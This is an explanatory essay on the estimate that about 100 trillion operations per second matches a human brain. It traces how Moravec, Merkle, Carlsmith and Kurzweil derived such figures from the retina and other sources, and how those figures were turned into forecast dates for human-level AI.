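# Computing power equal to the brain's as a threshold for human-level AI: the figure of 100 trillion operations per second

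## What the 100 trillion figure claims, and how it becomes a date

Since the 1970s, some forecasters have tried to predict when human-level AI, meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks people can, will arrive by comparing computers with brains. They estimate how many operations per second a machine would need to equal a human brain, measure how fast computing is getting cheaper, and project when an affordable machine will reach that number. The best-known estimate is 100 trillion (10^14) operations per second. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, got it by scaling up from the retina, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later adopted it. Other estimates range from 10^12 to above 10^20, a more than hundred-million-fold difference.

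The claim is that a computer doing about 100 trillion (10^14) operations per second has the raw power of a human brain. Such a figure is a parity threshold, the speed at which its author estimates a computer matches the brain. "Raw" means that the comparison covers only hardware, so a machine can reach the threshold and still have no program that does anything intelligent.

### An operation is not a fixed unit

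Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS. One MIPS is a million instructions per second, so this comes to 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second. An instruction is a very small job, such as adding two 10-digit numbers or storing the result at a given place in memory (Moravec, *Rise of the Robots*).

Other authors count floating-point operations instead. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format like scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second. In these units the threshold is 100 teraFLOP/s, or 100 trillion FLOP/s. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2020) summarises Carlsmith's investigation for the funder then named Open Philanthropy. He noted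 that a V100, a graphics processor costing about $10,000, could reach roughly that speed.

Instructions and FLOPs measure different things. Storing a number is an instruction but not a FLOP, so a program that mostly moves data can run billions of instructions while doing little arithmetic. The work in a FLOP also varies, because computers hold numbers to more or fewer digits. A chip can usually do several less precise multiplications with the circuitry and time that one precise multiplication takes. Carlsmith put the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s; in its less exact "single precision" mode, the same machine does about 10^18. Comparing a threshold in one unit with a machine's rating in another can therefore produce a large error even if the estimate for the brain is correct.

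Several estimates use a third unit, the arrival of one spike at one synapse. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, the cells that do most of its signalling. A neuron signals by sending a spike, a brief electrical pulse, along a fibre to synapses, the junctions through which it influences other neurons. There are about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, in *Brain limits*, multiplied 10^15 synapses by about 10 impulses per second to get 10^16 synapse operations per second. Carlsmith thinks that neurons spike far less often, between 0.1 and 1 times per second on average, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second. Comparing this with a computer requires converting arrivals into arithmetic. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per arrival, and using 100 instead of 1 raises the top of his range from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

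Moravec's ratings give the speed a general-purpose computer would need to imitate something, which can be very different from the speed at which the thing itself does general calculation. He rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 3 million MIPS when it played chess but only a thousand MIPS for general purposes. Imitating a person takes 100 million MIPS on his estimate, yet a person doing calculations manages less than a millionth of a MIPS, which is under one instruction per second. So "equal in power to a brain" has to mean "fast enough to do the brain's job with some suitable program". The figure of 10^14 operations per second is an estimate of that speed, and nobody has measured that many operations in a brain.

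The threshold is also a rate, like a speed in kilometres per hour. Multiplying it by time gives a total: about 9 × 10^18 operations in a day, or 3 × 10^21 in a year. The distinction matters because running a finished AI model requires a certain rate of computing for as long as someone is using it, while training, which produces the model by adjusting it against examples, requires a total. That total is often very large because training a system means running it many times. Carlsmith points out that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games. Moravec had already separated the two requirements in 1998. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps with 1,000 times the power that would fit in a robot, to do the learning once, and the makers to copy the results into many robots. His 10^14 is the speed of the robot's own computer. Some later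 forecasters have used the training total as the threshold instead.

### Four claims behind one number

People who cite the figure may have any of these in mind:

- Sufficiency: with the right software, 10^14 operations per second is enough to do what a brain does.
- Necessity: a slower computer could not do it.
- Simulation: a computer this fast could simulate a brain.
- Timing: human-level AI will arrive at about the time this much power becomes cheap.

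The argument for sufficiency is that brains exist, so enough computing to reproduce what a brain does would be enough for human-level AI, even if better designs might need less. Carlsmith made only this kind of claim. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would suffice, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create", and he stressed how unsettled the neuroscience was.

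This does not show that so much computing power is necessary, and Carlsmith explains why with an analogy. Suppose a builder wants to know whether he has enough bricks to bridge a river, and he has one old bridge to study. If it is made of brick, he can count the bricks and learn that, say, 100,000 are enough, but not whether a better design would need half as many. If it is made of steel, he can still try to work out a number of bricks that would be enough, but the question of which number is "equivalent" to the bridge has no definite answer until he says what he wants to know. The brain is like the steel bridge. Carlsmith sorts the possible meanings of "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" into four groups and finds problems with each. He also gives reasons to suspect that the brain is a wasteful design by a computer's standards, because neurons are noisy and duplicate one another's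 work, and because evolution had to keep the brain small, energy-efficient and able to grow, and could not redesign it from scratch.

Moravec's figure is for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish together, without modeling the neurons themselves. Dividing 10^14 instructions per second among 10^11 neurons leaves 1,000 per second for each. A real neuron can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second, so Moravec judged the allowance "probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron". Whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain does, is a different goal, and the thresholds for it are generally much higher.

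An estimate about the brain becomes a forecast about AI once timing is added. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an online extract from his book, Moravec held that the growth of computing power determines how quickly intelligent machines arrive. He added that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, for instance when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

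The meaning of the resulting year depends on which of these claims a forecaster accepts. If 10^14 operations per second is enough but less might also do, processing speed is no longer the obstacle once that much computing becomes cheap, and human-level AI could come earlier. If at least 10^14 is needed but might not be enough, the year it becomes cheap is the earliest possible date for human-level AI at that price. To treat that year as the expected date, a forecaster has to believe that 10^14 is both necessary and sufficient, and make the major assumption that the software will be ready when the hardware is.

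### From a threshold to a year

The calculation assumes that price-performance, the operations per second that a fixed sum of money buys, doubles at regular intervals. If the doubling time is D years, then after t years the same money buys 2^(t/D) times as much. Setting that growth equal to the gap between the power required and the power available, and solving for t, gives:

year = starting year + doubling time × log2(required power / power available now)

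The logarithm gives the number of doublings still to come. The starting machine has to be in the chosen price range, and both powers have to be in the same unit, so an imprecise definition of an operation makes the result imprecise too.

Moravec forecast that cheap machines with the required power would appear in the 2020s. He read this date off a graph of historical prices, but his paper also gives the numbers needed to check it. The power available to individual AI programs had reached 500 MIPS by 1998. The threshold of 100 million MIPS is 200,000 times that, or 17.6 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, reaching it would take a little over 26 years, until 2024.

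If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing power as he estimated, computers need another 3.3 doublings. At 1.5 years per doubling, that delays the date by about 5 years, to 2029. If it takes a hundred times as much, the delay is about 10 years, to 2034. The delay depends only on the size of the error and the doubling time.

| Threshold too low by a factor of | Delay if power doubles every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
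|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 years | 5.0 years | 6.6 years |
| 100 | 6.6 years | 10.0 years | 13.3 years |
| 1,000 | 10.0 years | 14.9 years | 19.9 years |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 years | 29.9 years | 39.9 years |

This is why such forecasts look so sturdy. An error of a factor of ten would ruin most engineering calculations, but here it moves the date by only five years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, for example, Moravec recalled an earlier estimate of 10 trillion operations per second for the whole brain, which he had expected to find in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. By 1998 he had raised the speed to 100 trillion and lowered the price to $1,000. The new target required a hundred times as much computing power per dollar, which at 18 months per doubling should have delayed the date by a decade, yet he still forecast the 2020s. Faster growth had made up the difference. By his count,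 computers were doubling in power every 12 months in the late 1990s, compared with every 18 months in the 1980s and every two years before that.

Larger differences in the threshold do change the forecast date, though, and published thresholds differ by far more than a factor of a hundred. Going from 10^12 to 10^20 operations per second takes almost 27 doublings, or about 40 years at 18 months each, which is enough to move a forecast from this decade to the 2060s.

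The doubling time matters even more than the threshold, because the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed. Starting again from 500 MIPS in 1998, Moravec's three historical doubling times give arrival dates of about 2016, 2024 and 2033, a spread of nearly 18 years for the same threshold. At a steady 18 months per doubling, the threshold would have to rise more than 3,000-fold to move the date as far. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil gives a doubling time of about sixteen months. This agrees with his statement that a dollar then bought about 11,200 times as much computing power, after inflation, as in 2005, since that is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years. Moravec had expected the doubling time, then 12 months, to keep shrinking.

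### What the formula has no term for

The formula does not cover software, so even an accurate date for cheap hardware would not establish when human-level AI will arrive. Moravec and Kurzweil both knew this and made separate arguments that the programs would come. Moravec pointed out that AI researchers had worked with about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, and that programs for reading text and recognising speech began to succeed once they had more computing power. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil said it was widely accepted that the hardware would exist within about twenty years, but called the question of software "more controversial".

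Part of this gap can be measured because training, as Carlsmith observes, turns computing power and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. But training also requires more hardware. Moravec guessed that the factory computer would need 1,000 times the power of the robot's. At 18 months per doubling, a developer with only the robot's hardware budget would have to wait about 15 years longer for the training machine than for the robot, while one with 1,000 times that budget would have no extra wait. Data is harder to include in this calculation because it does not get cheaper on the same schedule as chips, and Carlsmith warns that the power to run a system may be available while the resources to train it remain out of reach. He also notes that machines need memory and enough bandwidth to move data in and out of it, neither of which is included in a count of operations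 per second.

The formula accounts for money only through the choice of starting machine. Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the Singularity, his name for the merging of human and machine intelligence, also depends on spending. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his argument by the research group AI Impacts, he combines the price of computing in the early 2030s with the amount people spend on it each year. Budget has just as large an effect on the date for a single brain's worth of computing power. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS. Starting from 3 million MIPS leaves only five doublings to the threshold, which at 18 months each end around 2006, about 18 years before the date for the cheap machine. Moravec expected supercomputers to pass the threshold within a decade, but he chose the later date because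 he did not believe that anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial person while "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available".

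## Moravec's estimate from the retina

To estimate the brain's computing power in instructions per second, Moravec needed a part of the nervous system whose job a computer could already do. He chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. It lies at the edge of the nervous system, so researchers can study it even in living animals, and Moravec considered its function "straightforward compared with the brain's other mysteries". He had spent years writing robot vision programs that did something similar. He could count the instructions such programs used, treat the total as the retina's computing power, and scale it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, calls this the functional method, because it starts from what tissue does rather than how its cells do it.

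### From the eye to the whole brain

A human retina has about 100 million neurons of five kinds. Light-sensitive cells feed horizontal cells, which spread sideways, and narrower bipolar cells. Amacrine cells add cross-connections, and ganglion cells send the results down the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. Moravec treated each fibre as signalling whether the brightness in one small patch of the image changes from place to place (an edge) or from moment to moment (motion).

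One image therefore needs a million detections. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions for each, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second:

10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying 10^9 by 10^5 gives 10^14.

Moravec had used similar inputs two decades earlier, in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He put the eye's rate at ten images a second, arguing that special mechanisms detect faster flicker. He also reported that a simple vision program, which subtracted the local average brightness from each point of a 256-by-256 picture, took at least 10 seconds on a PDP-10, even with tight hand-coding. The PDP-10, the standard computer of AI laboratories, ran at just under a million instructions per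 second, so the program needed about 150 instructions per point, close to the 100 he used in 1998.

The estimate allows 10 instructions per second for each neuron in the retina, compared with 1,000 for each neuron in the brain as a whole. Moravec could accept such low figures because his programs imitate groups of about a thousand neurons, and each group in the brain gets a million instructions per second. A robot's edge detector, for example, compares brightness values directly, without simulating individual bipolar cells. Moravec noted that almost all nervous systems contain groups of about a thousand neurons.

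### How the figure moved from 10^12 to 10^14

Moravec's 1998 figure was his third estimate. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled the earlier two and the dates he had given with them.

| When | Operations per second | Method | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | Switching in neurons compared with switching in circuits | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
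| Late 1970s | 10^12 | The same | A supercomputer, given the effort that weapons laboratories received | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | Retina, scaled by volume | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's 1976 essay works out the switching comparison in numbers. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing once a millisecond. That is one bit per neuron per millisecond, or 4 × 10^13 bits per second. By the same measure, a PDP-10 managed about 8.5 million bits per second. Moravec called the brain a million times more powerful, although the division gives nearly five million. A million machines at about 1 MIPS each make 10^12 operations per second. The assumption about firing overstates the brain's capacity, because most neurons fire far less often than once a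 millisecond, and a neuron that is almost always silent conveys much less than one bit per millisecond.

The essay also contains an early calculation from the retina. Moravec assumed that the visual parts of the brain compute as intensively as the retina does, and that they contain about a thousand layers of simple operations. A million points, a thousand layers and ten images a second make 10^10 point operations per second. Since a PDP-10 needed 160 seconds to apply one operation to a million points, matching human vision would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. He then cut this to 100,000, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of the picture. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) describes the million-fold gap as "derived in two different ways". The two estimates agree only loosely, since the lower figure covers vision alone and the switching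 figure covers the whole brain.

In 1976 Moravec expected that a million dollars would buy a machine as powerful as the human brain within ten years. He assumed that computing would become 100 times cheaper in the first five years and another 10 times cheaper in the next five. The doubling times he later published imply an improvement of about 64-fold over that decade, rather than the 1,000-fold he had forecast.

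Between 1974 and 1998, Moravec pushed back his expected date for human-level AI by more than forty years, only partly because he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power. Raising that estimate a hundredfold accounts for about 10 years at 18 months per doubling. Lowering the budget for the machine from, say, $3 billion to $1,000 adds more than 21 doublings, or about 32 years. Moravec kept moving to cheaper machines because he stopped expecting anyone to pay for the expensive ones. By the end of the 1970s he saw that there would be no Apollo project for AI, and by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely.

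Moravec also thought the finished robot would come later than its computer. He expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040, in a passage quoted in *Early retirement*, a Foresight Institute blog post that compares his dates with Kurzweil's.

The middle figure, 10^13, is difficult to reconstruct. Moravec published it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and according to his 2004 account, he got it by scaling up the retina's 10^9 by neuron count. That requires the brain to have 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. His 1998 paper gives 100 billion neurons for the brain and 100 million for the retina, a ratio of only 1,000, which yields 10^12, the same as his 1974 figure. The result would be 10^13 if the brain had 10^12 neurons, which Merkle's *Brain limits* gives as the top of a range that starts at 10^10. It is unclear whether Moravec used that number, because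 his 2004 account omits the neuron counts.

Moravec later switched from neuron count to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. With the 1998 numbers, this change alone raises the estimate a hundredfold.

### Measuring the retina again

The factor of 100,000 does not follow from the dimensions Moravec gives. He describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain is 30,000 times as large. To get a factor of 100,000, the retina would have to be about 5.5 millimetres square.

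Real retinas are much bigger. The human retina lines most of the inside of the eye and covers about 11 square centimetres, with an average thickness of roughly a quarter of a millimetre. Its volume is about 0.27 cubic centimetres, which makes the brain about 5,500 times as large.

Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, later counted only the circuitry that detects edges and motion, not the light detectors. He described this circuitry as a patch two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick. If the patch is round, the brain has about 48,000 times its volume. In the passage that the Foresight Institute quotes, he compared weights. The retina's processing circuitry weighs 0.02 grams and the brain weighs 75,000 times as much, and he rounded the resulting estimate back up to 10^14 instructions per second.

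Leaving out the light detectors is reasonable, since they do a job that brain tissue does not. But the remaining circuitry is a tenth of a millimetre thick and covers the whole retina, an area of 11 square centimetres. Its volume is therefore 0.11 cubic centimetres, and the ratio of brain volume to retinal circuitry falls to about 14,000.

| Way of comparing brain and retina | Brain is larger by a factor of | Operations per second for the brain |
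|---|---|---|
| Moravec's 1998 ratio | 100,000 | 10^14 |
| Weight of circuitry, 0.02 grams | 75,000 | 7.5 × 10^13 |
| Circuitry in a round patch two centimetres wide | 48,000 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Moravec's 1998 dimensions, at their largest | 30,000 | 3 × 10^13 |
| Circuitry over the retina's full area | 14,000 | 1.4 × 10^13 |
| Whole retina at its full size | 5,500 | 5.5 × 10^12 |
| Number of neurons in the 1998 paper | 1,000 | 10^12 |

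All these results use Moravec's figure of 10^9 operations per second for the retina itself. Correcting the retina's size lowers the estimate for the whole brain to about 10^13, close to his 1988 estimate.

Merkle used a higher figure for the retina. He assumed that each ganglion cell compares the brightness at the centre of its patch with the brightness around it, which takes about 100 additions, and that it does so 100 times a second. A million cells then perform 10^10 additions per second, ten times Moravec's figure. Merkle scaled this by neuron count, taking the brain to be 100 to 10,000 times larger than the retina, and got 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. He described this as good agreement with Moravec, but the range spans a factor of 100 and would agree with almost any of Moravec's figures.

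### What a hundred instructions leave out

Correcting the retina's size lowers the estimate, but a fuller account of what the retina does could raise it again. A hundred instructions are enough for one simple comparison of brightness. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which Trenholm and colleagues found that motion-sensitive neurons in the mouse retina act together to mark the front edge of a moving object. They place that edge at nearly the same position whatever the object's speed, which a program that only flags a change in brightness does not do.

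Neuroscientists have since trained artificial neural networks to predict how retinal neurons respond to images. Counting the operations in such a network gives another estimate of the retina's computation, which can be scaled up to the whole brain. Carlsmith's count of spikes arriving at synapses gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain, and he reports that some estimates based on these retinal networks are higher. The networks can update more often than the ten times a second Moravec assumed. A model that Maheswaranathan and colleagues published in 2019 updates 100 times a second.

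Carlsmith treats these estimates as even weaker evidence than the other functional ones. They may well be too high, because researchers train such a network to match recordings accurately, and a program that needs less computation might produce the same output. Still, the possible error is large. If each detection takes 10,000 instructions, Moravec's scaling gives 10^16 for the brain, and scaling from the whole retina at its true size gives about 5 × 10^14.

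The count also depends on the programming and the hardware. In 1976 Moravec pointed out that running the same vision routines in interpreted Lisp, a convenient but slow programming language, would take 10 to 100 times as many computers. He also suggested taking PDP-10s apart and rewiring their components for the task. In the 1978 version he guessed that the parts of one machine might then do the work of 100,000 intact ones. His figure of 10^14 therefore assumes a general-purpose computer running carefully optimised code. A specialised machine might need a tenth of that or less, by his own estimate of the efficiency lost to generality.

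### Scaling from one tissue to another

Moravec's last step assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as the same volume of retina. Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, defended this by arguing that neurons throughout the brain seem to do about as much work as those in the visual system. Read literally, this supports scaling by the number of neurons, which gives a much lower figure than scaling by volume. Volume is the better measure only if larger neurons do correspondingly more computing, which they might, since they have room for more synapses. But much of the brain's volume is long-distance wiring, which the retina has little of.

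The Foresight Institute blog post makes the point about wiring and adds that evolution has probably optimised the retina heavily for its one function. Its author concluded that Moravec's figure was a reasonable upper bound and that the true requirement was between 10 and 100 trillion operations per second. He also observed that the retina does not learn, but this counts against lowering the figure, because tissue that learns has to do extra work. Carlsmith lists the computing needed for learning among his largest uncertainties.

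Other critics thought Moravec's number far too low. In *Potential for computers to be as intelligent as humans*, the student jrohwer asked whether the 1998 paper could convince Professor Paul Grobstein. Grobstein replied that it could not, saying that Moravec had taken one of the retina's many tasks and presumed it characteristic of the entire nervous system. This objection is fair, but Grobstein's own number is much worse than Moravec's. He multiplied 10^12 neurons by a million signals per second each and called the result 10^18 MIPS. The product is 10^18 instructions per second, or 10^12 MIPS, so he overstated it by a factor of a million. His firing rate is also about a thousand times too high if, as Moravec says, a neuron can produce at most about 1,000 pulses a second. With that rate, Grobstein's method gives 10^15 operations per second, only ten times Moravec's figure.

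Grobstein made a better point later in the exchange, when the student objected that most neurons are quiet most of the time. He replied that neurons also process signals without firing, and that only one of the retina's five cell types, the ganglion cells, fires spikes. An estimate based on counting spikes would therefore miss much of what the retina does. Moravec's method avoids this because it is based only on the retina's output.

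Moravec also applied his conversion to smaller brains. He matched a robot running at 100 MIPS with a housefly, which has about 100,000 neurons. His example was Navlab, a vehicle that could follow roads. A housefly finds food, avoids being swatted and lands on ceilings, and there is no obvious way to decide whether that is harder than following a road. These comparisons make the scale easier to picture, but they are too rough to reveal whether the conversion is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

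Carlsmith gives functional estimates less weight than estimates that count the brain's signals. For the retina, he cites its differences from the rest of the brain as a reason. In 2000 Moravec himself called his step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

### Deep Blue and the memory ratio

One of Moravec's two other pieces of evidence for 10^14 was Deep Blue, whose special chips examined 200 million chess positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers spend about 16,000 instructions on each position, so an ordinary computer would need 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second to keep up. Moravec therefore rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, 1/30 of his figure for the brain. Since Deep Blue and Kasparov played at about the same level, he inferred that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. He found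 this plausible and took it as support for the estimate from the retina.

Nobody has measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec got 1/30 by dividing one estimate by another, and nearly any figure for the brain would have given him a believable fraction. A figure of 10^13 would have given about 1/3, and 10^16 about 1/3,000, which is easy to accept for a brain that evolved to do other things. The comparison would rule out figures below 3 × 10^12 only if a person needs as much computing as Deep Blue to play that well. Deep Blue's builders gave no reason to think so. They credited its play largely to raw speed, which let it look ahead an average of fourteen half-moves, and they had not designed it to think like a human.

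The same reasoning gives absurd results for weaker players. In his 1978 essay, Moravec mentioned that a program from Northwestern University had won the Minnesota Open in March 1977 against strong amateurs and experts. It ran on a Control Data Cyber-176. By his account, the largest scientific computers were then about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10, so this one did no more than about 100 MIPS, a millionth of his figure for the brain. By the Deep Blue argument, the experts it beat were using their brains at a millionth of full efficiency, and Kasparov was 30,000 times as efficient as they were. Moravec half-conceded this when he wrote that "hardly anyone else" could match Kasparov's 1/30. More likely, brute-force programs need enormous increases in speed for modest gains in strength, so their speed is a poor measure of human brainpower.

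Moravec's other evidence was a match between memory and speed. He supposed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, which makes 100 million megabytes. He estimated the brain's speed at 100 million MIPS, so the ratio is one megabyte per MIPS. Computers had had about the same ratio throughout their history. The earliest had a few thousand bytes of memory and did a few thousand calculations per second, and the supercomputers of 1990 had a billion bytes and did a billion calculations per second. A machine with this ratio takes about a second to run through its whole memory.

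But computers have this ratio of memory to speed because customers prefer it, which is no reason to expect the same ratio in a brain. A machine with too little memory for its speed seems fast but can run only small programs, and one with too much runs large programs unpleasantly slowly. Moravec acknowledged that manufacturers configure computers to suit human time scales, and that machines for other purposes, such as video processors or time-lapse security cameras, have very different ratios.

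The match is also less exact than it looks. Moravec's figure of one byte per synapse was a guess, and if the brain has 10^15 synapses, as some counts suggest, the ratio becomes ten megabytes per MIPS. The ratio varied about as much among commercial computers. The early Macintosh models Moravec cites all ran at half a MIPS, but their memory ranged from an eighth of a megabyte to four megabytes, a 32-fold range within one product line. Agreement to within a factor of ten between the brain and computers would therefore not be surprising even if his estimate of the brain's speed were wrong.

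### McCarthy's objection

All of these calculations rest on the assumption that AI was short of computing power. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, disagreed. Moravec recalled him writing in many essays that existing computers were sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

McCarthy (1976) disputed Moravec's essay of the same year in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He held that the computers of the time, if programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He also saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce either one even with a billion times as much computing power, a thousand times more than the million-fold increase Moravec was asking for.

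Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and that computers were merely too slow to run them. McCarthy called this "simply false" and also proposed a test. By Moravec's own numbers, he pointed out, a PDP-10 should be able to process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. A newer model, the KL-10, would need about nine hours. If the right program existed, Moravec could run it overnight and show everyone the result. This is a strong argument because a slow computer with the right program still gives the right answer eventually, so if it gives no answer even after days of computing, something other than speed is missing.

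Moravec replied that slow computers also prevent people from finding the right program. He described his attempts to make a vehicle drive around obstacles using a television camera. Each picture took several minutes to process, and he often needed tens of pictures to see the effect of a change to the program, so a single test could last hours. Some promising changes, such as taking pictures more often than every two feet, needed hardly any new programming but would have made a test last days or weeks. He compared the situation to early aviation, in which Langley's steam-powered aircraft struggled for lack of power and designers refined their wings most effectively once they had aeroplanes that flew, however badly. Carlsmith records that when the economist Robin Hanson questioned Moravec's later forecast, Moravec again called computer power "the pacing factor for AI".

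In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec also explained why so many AI researchers had shared McCarthy's view. Early computers did the arithmetic of thousands of clerks, so they looked more than powerful enough for thought. But people are extremely bad at arithmetic, using tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. If a surgeon could rewire a brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, the brain would calculate a million times as fast as those computers. Vision researchers could see the shortfall because a single image filled the memory of a 1-MIPS machine and took hours to analyze seriously.

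Programs from the 1990s suggest that computing power can replace some of the missing ideas. Moravec wrote that the best vision programs at 1 MIPS were finely hand-crafted, while programs at 100 MIPS could consider many more hypotheses and used automatic learning to set their parameters better than a programmer could. A group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated the speech recogniser Sphinx II in 1992. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuitry, and learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. People still had to invent the learning method, so McCarthy was right that speed alone would not be enough, though he had allowed in 1976 that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase" his student wanted. Sphinx II shows that more computing helped, but it is not evidence about whether 10^14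 operations per second is the right amount for a whole brain.

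## Kurzweil's changing figures and fixed dates

Ray Kurzweil has published estimates of the brain's computing power since 1990 that differ by a factor of more than a hundred, but his two best-known dates have not changed. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges exchanging text messages with it and with people could not tell which was the machine. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he repeated that date and put the Singularity in 2045, and he restated both in 2024. A hundredfold change in the estimate should change any date calculated from it, so either something else changed to compensate or the dates never depended much on the threshold.

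### From 2 × 10^16 to 10^14

In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil estimated that human vision alone performs the equivalent of 100 trillion multiplications per second, according to a summary on Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. A typical personal computer of the time could perform 100,000.

Two years later he had a figure for the whole brain. Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, a column for *Library Journal*, multiplied three numbers:

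10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

Kurzweil used the same multiplication in his 1999 book, assuming that every connection computes 200 times a second without pause. Replacing the 200 with one spike per second, the top of Carlsmith's range for the average firing rate, gives 10^14.

In the 1992 column, Kurzweil also forecast that a personal "neural computer" would reach 2 × 10^16 by 2012. He started from the Ricoh RN100, a specialised machine that handled 128 million connections per second, about 150 million times too slow. Closing that gap requires 27 doublings, which would take until 2033 at 18 months each. He got 2012 by applying Moore's law twice, arguing that both the number of computing elements in a machine and the speed of each would double every 18 months, so its power would quadruple. Price-performance did not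 grow that quickly. By the figures he gave in 2024, $1,000 in 2023 bought at most a fortieth of 2 × 10^16.

For *The Singularity Is Near*, he switched to functional estimates like Moravec's. For sight, he used Moravec's figure of 10^14, from the version that scales up the retina by weight. For hearing, he relied on the neuroscientist Lloyd Watts, whose software imitates parts of the auditory system. Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10^11 calculations per second. Kurzweil wrote that the regions responsible contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so he multiplied by 1,000 and got 10^14 again. This result is a maximum, because regions with a larger share of the neurons would need less scaling up.

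His other example was a University of Texas simulation of a piece of the cerebellum, which helps control movement. The simulation needed 10^8 calculations per second for 10^4 neurons, or 10,000 for each neuron. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would need 10^15 calculations per second.

Kurzweil thought the closeness of these results corroborated the method. But he scaled the retina by weight and the other two regions by number of neurons. Using neurons for all of them gives a much wider spread:

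| Region | Operations per second per neuron | Kurzweil's figure for the brain | Figure if scaled by neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 10 | 10^14 | 10^12 |
| Sound localisation | 1,000 | 10^14 | 10^14 |
| Cerebellum | 10,000 | 10^15 | 10^15 |

The estimates still disagree when both are scaled by size. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blog review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, points out that the cerebellum holds three quarters of the brain's neurons in a tenth of its volume. At 10,000 operations per second each, those neurons need 7.5 × 10^14 operations per second. Scaling by volume to the whole brain gives 7.5 × 10^15, which is 75 times the figure from the retina. Kurzweil's results agree to within a factor of ten only because he changed the measure from one region to the next.

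He then adopted 10^16 as a cautious figure for the rest of the book. It was ten times his highest result and close to the 2 × 10^16 he had used before. He thought copying a particular person's memories and personality would take far more, because a computer would have to model individual neurons in detail. To estimate that, he returned to his old multiplication and rounded the result to 10^16 synaptic events per second. He allowed 1,000 calculations for each event, up from one in 1999, which gave 10^19 calculations per second.

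By 2024 Kurzweil's figure had dropped from 10^16 to 10^14, a change the blog reviewer noticed. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, however, Kurzweil presents 10^14 as an old position. He says that in a 1993 debate with his mentor Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, he argued that about 10^14 calculations per second were needed "to begin to emulate human intelligence".

That is hard to reconcile with the estimate for the whole brain that he published in November 1992 and again in 1999, which was 200 times higher. The words "to begin to" may mean that he offered Minsky a minimum. Or he may have been thinking of the 100 trillion connections in the 1992 column, all computing at the same moment, which he multiplies by 200 to reach the higher figure. Either would explain the memory.

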